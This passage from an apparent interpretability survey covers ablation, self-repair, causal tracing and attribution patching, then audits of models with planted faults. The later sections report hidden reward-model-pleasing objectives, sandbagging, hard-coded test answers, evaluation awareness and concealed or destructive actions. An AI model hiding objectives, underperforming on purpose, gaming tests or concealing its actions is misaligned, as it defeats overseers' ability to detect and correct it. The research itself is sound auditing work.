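In this example, B does the same thing whether or not A is present, but in real models, later layers can change what they do when an earlier layer is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

Researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer. A logit is the score that the model converts into a probability. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output and let later layers recompute their outputs. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the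 later layers that rely on it.

In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn this self-repair from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but this model was trained without dropout.

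Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary training text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where DE is the head's direct effect on the correct next token. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

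Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in several model families. The repair was usually partial, but it varied so much between tokens that a head's average repair poorly predicts the repair on any one prompt. On some tokens, removing a helpful head even raised the correct token's logit.

Part of this effect has nothing to do with other components taking over. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so every remaining contribution grows. If $S'$ is the new divisor and no other component reacts, then

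$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

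Another part comes from erasure, in which a later component cancels some of an earlier component's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The logit would fall by the same amount if a backup component added 0.7 only when the head was missing. But with erasure, the head's net contribution was only 0.3 from the start. An investigator can distinguish the two by recording the later component's output before and after the removal. With erasure it goes from −0.7 to 0, and with a backup it goes from 0 to 0.7.

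Layers also partly cancel each other's outputs in ordinary use. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers doubled one layer's output, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's output often shifted towards the missing direction instead, especially early in the model. They caution that this last effect may be a separate kind of self-repair, and that such large changes don't occur in normal use.

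Ablation is still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair seldom hides them. Components of moderate importance are easier to miss.

### What should replace the missing output?

An investigator who removes a component has to replace its output with something else. Suppose a head adds 6 to the score for a harmful answer on one prompt, 5 on average over all prompts, and 1 on a harmless version of that prompt.

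| Replacement | Head's new contribution | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 |
| Average over all prompts | 5 | −1 |
| Value from the harmless prompt | 1 | −5 |

Each result is correct, but they measure different things. Setting the head's output to zero also removes the constant part it contributes on every prompt, which later layers may rely on. Replacing the output with its average keeps that constant part and removes only how the output on this prompt differs from the average. Using the output from another prompt measures the difference between the two prompts, so the result depends on which prompt the investigator picks. McGrath and colleagues found large differences between replacement prompts and used 15 for each test.

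Zero is also the replacement most likely to push activations outside their normal range. Rushing and Nanda compared all three replacements on a head in Pythia-160M, using the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor $S$ shrank on 91% of these tokens with values from other text, 99% with the average and 100% with zero. In another test, they set a last-layer head's output to zero, and the correct token's logit sometimes rose even though the head had been contributing positively to it. No later attention head or MLP reads this head's output, so rescaling must have caused the rise. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed.

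When a fault came from fine-tuning, the component's output in the original model on the same prompt is often a better replacement, because it removes only what fine-tuning changed. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* used this method on attention heads. Even then, a head's output may differ only because fine-tuning changed the earlier layers that feed it.

### Is the place where a fact is found the best place to edit it?

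If these experiments show where a model stores something, that should be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on facts using causal tracing, a method introduced by Kevin Meng and colleagues. The investigator adds random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" in a prompt about the city where it stands. In one example, this lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The investigator then copies in activations from a run without the noise, a few layers at a time, and measures how much of the probability returns.

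Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. They then used ROME, which makes a rank-1 change to one MLP matrix, to replace each fact with a false one, and repeated the edit at nine layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing results for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well for facts with stronger traces there (a correlation of −0.13).

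ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation, even with three other editing methods or when the goal was to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They tested only short factual prompts and two fairly small models.

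Later evidence is mixed. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work confirmed the finding in more models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, layers with stronger traces were also better places to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33 because edits worked across a much wider range of layers. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so faulty tracing probably doesn't explain the difference. The LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who tested whether tracing helps choose a layer for each fact, not whether some layers are better overall.

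*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that editing the traced layers of Gemma 3 worked better than editing its last three layers on four of five measures. The last three layers are a fairly weak baseline, because the last layer was the least successful place to edit in GPT-J.

The layer that tracing identifies can also change with the prompt or the stage of training. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. In GPT-J, *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced the formula for a rule to layers 2–4 but instances of the rule to layers 13–15. *Moir* (2026) reports that instruction tuning moved the strongest trace in a Qwen3 model from layer 8 to layer 14.

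If a developer traces a fault to one layer and fixes the fault by editing that layer, the fix is not yet evidence that training stored the fault there. The developer can test this by trying the same kind of edit at several other layers. If those edits work equally well, the success of the original edit is not evidence of where the fault is stored.

### When fast estimates go wrong

Investigators often use gradients to estimate the effect of removing each component, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did for SAE features, instead of removing every component separately. This method treats the output as a linear function of the component's activation. Suppose the score for a harmful answer is $M(a) = 6a - a^2$, and a component's activation $a$ is 2. Setting it to 0 lowers the score from 8 to 0. The gradient at 2 is 6 − 4 = 2, so the estimated change is 2 × (−2) = −4, half the true change. If $a$ were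 3, where the gradient is zero, the estimated change would be zero, but the true change would be −9.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the approximation:

$$\Delta M \approx g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the activation, $g$ is the gradient, and $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. In the example $H$ is −2, so the extra term is ½ × (−2) × 4 = −4, and the total is the correct −8. The corrected estimate takes about three times as much computation as one backward pass.

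$H$ must include the effect of all later layers. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function had a correlation of only 0.04 with the curvature that mattered, and using it to correct the estimates made them worse.

The researchers tested the method on 14 combinations of model and task. They measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Without the correction, this error ranged from 7% to 69%. The table shows some of the results, including those for a version that divides the change into five smaller steps and corrects each one.

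| Model and task | Uncorrected | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.41% | 0.62% | not tested |
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

A single correction helped in 13 of the 14 cases. It overshot in Pythia-410M because the activation changed too much for the approximation to hold, and smaller steps fixed this. On factual recall, however, errors stayed above 30% in every model even with five steps.

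Errors of this size can keep an important component off a shortlist. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the uncorrected estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4. The corrected estimate ranked it 12th. Steering with the shortlisted features can show which of them don't matter, but it can't recover features that the estimate missed.

If the correction is large relative to the original estimate, the estimate may be wrong. In the worked example, the ratio of correction to estimate is 4/4 = 1. In Pythia-410M, flagging estimates with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. An investigator can then run exact tests on the flagged components. But even an exact test misses redundancy if it removes only one component at a time. In the example with heads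 A and B, the true effect of removing either head alone is zero.

### How certain is the measured effect?

Even when an intervention is exact, investigators run it on a limited sample of prompts, and a different sample might give a different answer. Zhang and Wang cite Maxime Méloux and colleagues, who found that results were unstable when prompts or settings changed.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a way to attach valid margins of error to such results. The investigator first states which prompts and which interventions the claim covers, then draws tests from both at random and scores each from 0 to 1. With $n$ tests, the true average has at least a 95% chance of lying within

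$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. For 2,000 tests, the margin is 0.03.

This margin is valid only if the investigator chooses $n$ in advance. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good produces false effects too often. A simple margin that stays valid under repeated checking is 0.07 after 2,000 tests. Asiaee reduced this to about 0.005 in GPT-2 Small with a method based on betting. For each possible value of the true average, the method places imaginary bets against that value as the scores arrive. If the value were correct, the bets would have at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so the method rules out any value whose bets reach that multiple. The resulting margin is narrower when the scores vary little.

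Testing all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and reporting the one with the strongest result makes a false positive more likely. An investigator can correct for this by dividing the usual 5% significance threshold by 144.

An explanation can fall within a narrow margin of the model's normal behaviour and still be wrong. When Asiaee restored the activations of 3 heads in the name-choosing task, GPT-2 Small recovered 96.4% of its normal behaviour on average, and with 13 heads it recovered 97.2%. Both results were reliably above 95%, so we can't use this threshold to tell which set of heads better describes the mechanism.

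The choice of intervention can matter more than sampling error. Asiaee simplified one layer of a small image classifier, then replaced some of the remaining units' values with those from another image in both the simplified and the original network. When each unit had a 10% chance of having its value replaced, the two networks gave the same answer 98.4% of the time. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 55.9% of the time. Asiaee describes the method as solving the estimation problem, which leaves open whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

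### Lesions in a system that people understand completely

Removal experiments can mislead even when researchers know every part of a system. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip, as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Some transistors were necessary for one game but not the other two.

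Each transistor in the chip helps with simple operations, such as adding numbers, that have no special connection with any game. A researcher who didn't know the chip's design might still conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong, because comparing only three behaviours makes them look specialised.

A similar mistake is possible when removing an attention head stops misaligned answers but leaves a few other test results unchanged. The head may perform a general operation that, among the behaviours tested, only the misaligned answers depended on. Testing the same removal on many unrelated tasks would make this easier to detect.

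## How well do these probes perform on known faults and on released models?

Jonas and Kording could tell that removing transistors had misled them because engineers already knew how the chip worked. Researchers can similarly test diagnostic methods for language models by having one team plant a fault in a model and having people who don't know the cause try to find it.

### A blind audit of a planted objective

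Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such a test. Researchers invented 52 errors that a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, might make. One was giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that presented all 52 errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five and new errors that the researchers introduced only during testing. Because these behaviours had nothing else in common, the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models.

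Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing how the first team had trained it. After a period of open-ended work, they received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams could search a sample of the training data, and all three succeeded. Their decisive step was finding the few documents about reward-model errors. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed. Anthropic warns that a real fault may not be traceable to such a convenient set of documents, and that four teams are too few to compare methods.

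The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a prompt about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the SAE features it activated, and found one that was most active on the incriminating documents. Anthropic found the documents equally well by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same prompt, so the success may not show that SAE features can extract knowledge the model was hiding.

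SAE features were more useful when the investigation began with the behaviour. For example, if the model puts chocolate in an omelette recipe, searching the training data for similar text finds only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes the recipe are for reward-model errors. Anthropic switched these features on and off and concluded that they cause the model to add the chocolate.

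These experiments connect a behaviour to an internal mediator, and the mediator to particular training documents. The auditors could be sure that the documents had caused the fault only because the first team had planted it. With an ordinary model, they would have had to retrain without the documents to confirm the cause.

### Describing activations in words

An investigator who uses an SAE has to work out what each feature means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that describes activations in ordinary text. A natural-language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One part receives an activation $h$ and writes a description. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation as $\hat h$. The researchers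 train both parts to make $\hat h$ close to $h$, and measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The trained autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

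This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and they often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. General themes are more reliable than specific details, and a claim is more reliable if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

The researchers also use the descriptions to steer the model. They edit a description, reconstruct an activation from each version, and subtract the original's activation from the edited one's to get a steering vector. They add this vector at one token, scaled relative to the length of the activation there.

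In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token in the formula and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. The model gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. This is reasonable evidence that the model's representation of the reward affected its choice, though only in a toy setting. In another test, steering to change a poem's planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

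The team then had automated agents audit the model from Anthropic's blind game. Agents that could use natural-language autoencoders found the root cause more often than agents with other tools. They could succeed without seeing the training documents, and the autoencoder could be trained without them too. The human team without data access had failed. The test covered only one planted objective, and finding it inside the model does not show which training data produced it.

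### Steering as a detector on many models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a much larger set of 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a bias toward Russia's geopolitical interests, and writing code that passes tests by hard-coding the expected answers. For each behaviour they made four versions of the model, two trained on example conversations and two on synthetic documents.

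An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model. The table shows how often it succeeded with chat alone and with some of the additional tools.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
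| A second model writes many pieces of text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up many conversations for the target to continue as the user | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many openings for the target's own answers | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Reports from an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

With honesty steering, the agent saw the model's normal answer next to a steered one. The steered answers often described faults the models didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. A steered answer that describes a fault is therefore poor evidence of that fault unless the investigator has checked that a healthy model doesn't give the same answer when steered.

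A second steering tool worked better. It used the difference between activations after openings that tend to draw out a confession and activations after ordinary openings. With this tool, the agent did better on 8 of the 14 behaviours than with chat alone.

The five tools that read or change activations helped most with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents. Their average success rate on this group was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. In the models that were hardest to get a confession from, the same tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Like Minder and colleagues, Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow fine-tunes may be unusually easy to diagnose.

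Some of the failures were due to the agent rather than the tools. In the models that hard-coded test answers, the SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and coding. The benchmark also scores only whether the agent names the behaviour, so an agent can succeed by correctly reporting a bias toward Russia without showing what mediates the bias or what in training caused it.

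### Brief training and noise as detectors

Taylor and colleagues gave their auditors the narrower task of deciding which of five models were scoring below their real ability, and on which tests. Two of the models were sandbagging. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours, could not train the models, and classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train, they classified two correctly.

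The auditors' most effective method was to fine-tune a model on one correctly answered test question. They trained for many epochs and kept the version with the highest score. One sandbagging model improved so much on so many tests that the auditors correctly identified it. They ran out of time to try the method on the one test where the other model was sandbagging. A later experiment raised that model's score on the test by about 35 percentage points, although it had been hiding only about 13 points of ability, so the size of the gain would have misled the auditors about how much it was sandbagging.

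The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging. One gained 10 points on a test of graduate-level science, and the auditors continued to suspect it of sandbagging. Sandbagging and non-sandbagging models both improved greatly at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the example. Choosing the best of many epochs inflates any model's gain, so a fair comparison would need to choose from the same number of epochs for each model.

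Training a model on one test and measuring its scores on others partly showed how widely it was sandbagging. When the researchers trained the broadly sandbagging model on one science answer, its tic-tac-toe score rose by 41 points. The model that was sandbagging on a single test improved on that test only after being trained on it. But a harmless reference model also improved across tasks, so such improvement does not prove sandbagging.

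Brief training restored the hidden ability in both sandbagging models, but adding noise to their weights did not do so reliably. Brief training is therefore the better way to find out what a model can do, though neither method reliably shows why the model underperformed before. Taylor and colleagues did not test steering, but they suggest steering with SAE features that seem related to sandbagging, or removing those features, to get stronger evidence about the cause.

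### Reading activations in behaviour nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tests whether reading activations helps to explain unexpected behaviour that nobody planted. Its automated method, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt and uses a model to find anything surprising. For each surprising behaviour, an agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how each edit changes the behaviour's frequency. In one case, the agent traced a Gemma model's mistake in a random-number function to misleading parameter names.

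The researchers used these results to test three tools: SAEs, natural-language autoencoders and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and predicted whether an edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also make five queries to one of the tools. None of the tools improved the predictions beyond reading the transcript alone, although all three had helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three model families.

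CHIVE tested tools that read activations rather than perturb them, so the result is not evidence that steering or ablation fails. But it helps explain why investigators need interventions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The agents had to infer the cause from this association, often across thousands of tokens of output.

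Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend testing causal claims by changing the prompt or the activations, and treating claims based only on tool outputs as suggestive. They apply this to Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes with its models. A card might report that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it considered that illegitimate, and reading activations can't establish this.

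The behaviours in CHIVE were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. More complex misconduct may have clearer internal representations, which would make it easier for the tools to detect. The edits identify what in a prompt triggers a behaviour, but not the mediator or the cause in training.

Two Qwen models trained on the measured outcomes became much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their own answers, although the training data included no examples with hints.

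### Steering against evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Released models have no planted cause to check a diagnosis against. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigates evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The model often said that a scenario looked like a test, and models rarely misbehave when they say this. Its good scores might therefore have depended partly on recognising the tests.

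The team trained an SAE on a snapshot of the model taken during post-training and used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model. On several tests of misalignment, features for fake, fictional or machine-generated text were among the ten features whose activity rose most. On one set of tests, the team measured activity only while the model read the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not explain the rise.

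The team also exaggerated the difference between two models' outputs. If $z$ is the score that a model gives a possible next token, the exaggerated score is

$$z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

With $\alpha$ = 1, a token that scored 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one gets a score of 4. Exaggerating the difference from Claude Sonnet 4 in this way made remarks about testing more frequent and often made them appear earlier in the answer.

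The team steered the final model against 14 vectors to test whether this awareness affected behaviour. Ten were SAE features, and four were differences between pairs of prompts, such as one calling the scenario fictional and one calling it real.

| Test | Remarked on being tested, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
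| Tempting scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not stated |

In the tempting scenarios, all 14 vectors reduced how often the model remarked on testing. Steering against ten random SAE features of the same length reduced these remarks less and produced no misaligned actions, so it is unlikely that the SAE features worked only by disturbing the model. The control is weaker for the four prompt differences, whose varying lengths the random features did not match. The counts are also small, since a rate of 1% on 100 prompts is a single response.

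In longer simulated conversations, steering against the feature for fake or suspicious content increased concerning behaviour more than steering with random features did. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue aims of its own.

Anthropic considers other explanations for these results. The vectors might combine awareness of testing with something related to ethics, although the prompt pairs didn't mention good or bad conduct. Steering might also have damaged the model's reasoning, since in one example the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should.

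The team also checked whether the features were related to behaviour without steering. It sampled 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot because the final model mentioned testing too often for a useful comparison. Among responses that did not mention testing, the activity of four features predicted misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance. Together with the steering results, this suggests that the features contribute to good behaviour in these tests but account for only a small part of it.

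Steering had a larger effect on the earlier snapshot, which was sometimes more misaligned than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic infers that later training also improved the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to evaluation awareness. That is plausible, but the final model may have behaved better partly because steering left more of its awareness in place. Almost every vector eliminated remarks about testing in the earlier snapshot but only reduced them in the final model.

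Comparing snapshots shows that the features became more active during post-training, but not which data or rewards caused the increase. Anthropic had used some scenarios in training that closely resembled the tempting ones. Those training scenarios are an obvious possible cause, but the system card doesn't report a run without them.

### Tracing a language fault in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made more progress in finding the training cause of a different fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

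The researchers examined five transcripts, each involving a different foreign language. In all five, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned that language long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to have inferred that the user's native language was not English. The researchers suspected that some fine-tuning examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the data.

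The team predicted this unusual defect before finding it, which is good evidence about the training cause. The paper does not report retraining without the faulty examples, which would have tested that cause directly. It also does not report steering against the representation of the inferred native language, so whether that representation caused the switch is untested.

### Emotion features in misaligned behaviour

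*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) reviews experiments on emotion features in two Claude models. In the first set, Sofroniew and colleagues used stories about 171 emotions to find a direction for each in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering toward desperation increased reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task, but did not make the text sound desperate. Steering away from calm also increased it and made the text visibly agitated.

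The second set comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Peiris, steering toward positive emotions made destructive actions more common. Steering toward negative emotions, or toward traits such as perfectionism, made them less common and led the model to deliberate more. Activity along the desperation direction rose when the model was stuck on a task and fell once it found a shortcut, though this is only a correlation.

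Steering with these directions can change how often the models misbehave, but this doesn't show that the directions represent emotions or that the models normally misbehave because of them. A story about desperation usually describes someone with few options left, so a direction computed from such stories may represent the situation as well as the feeling. Peiris argues that the situation, rather than the feeling, changes the model's behavior. That would explain why paranoia and perfectionism have similar effects, since both could make the model treat a situation as one that calls for care.

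Peiris is less convincing when she takes the composed tone of the desperation-steered answers as evidence that desperation was not the cause. A direction could affect what a model decides to do without affecting its tone.

Peiris proposes measuring the emotion directions in episodes where Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic analysed these episodes with SAE features and descriptions of activations. If the emotion readings stayed flat while features for concealment were active, monitoring emotions would miss this kind of misconduct. However, measuring activations alone could not establish what caused the concealment. A more direct test would use two sets of stories, one about characters who are trapped but calm and the other about characters who are desperate but have good options. Researchers could compute a direction from each set and steer with one while holding the model's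 reading along the other constant.

Peiris reports that the emotion directions come from pretraining on human writing, not from safety training. This may explain why the models have them, but it does not explain what in Mythos Preview's training made it take destructive actions.
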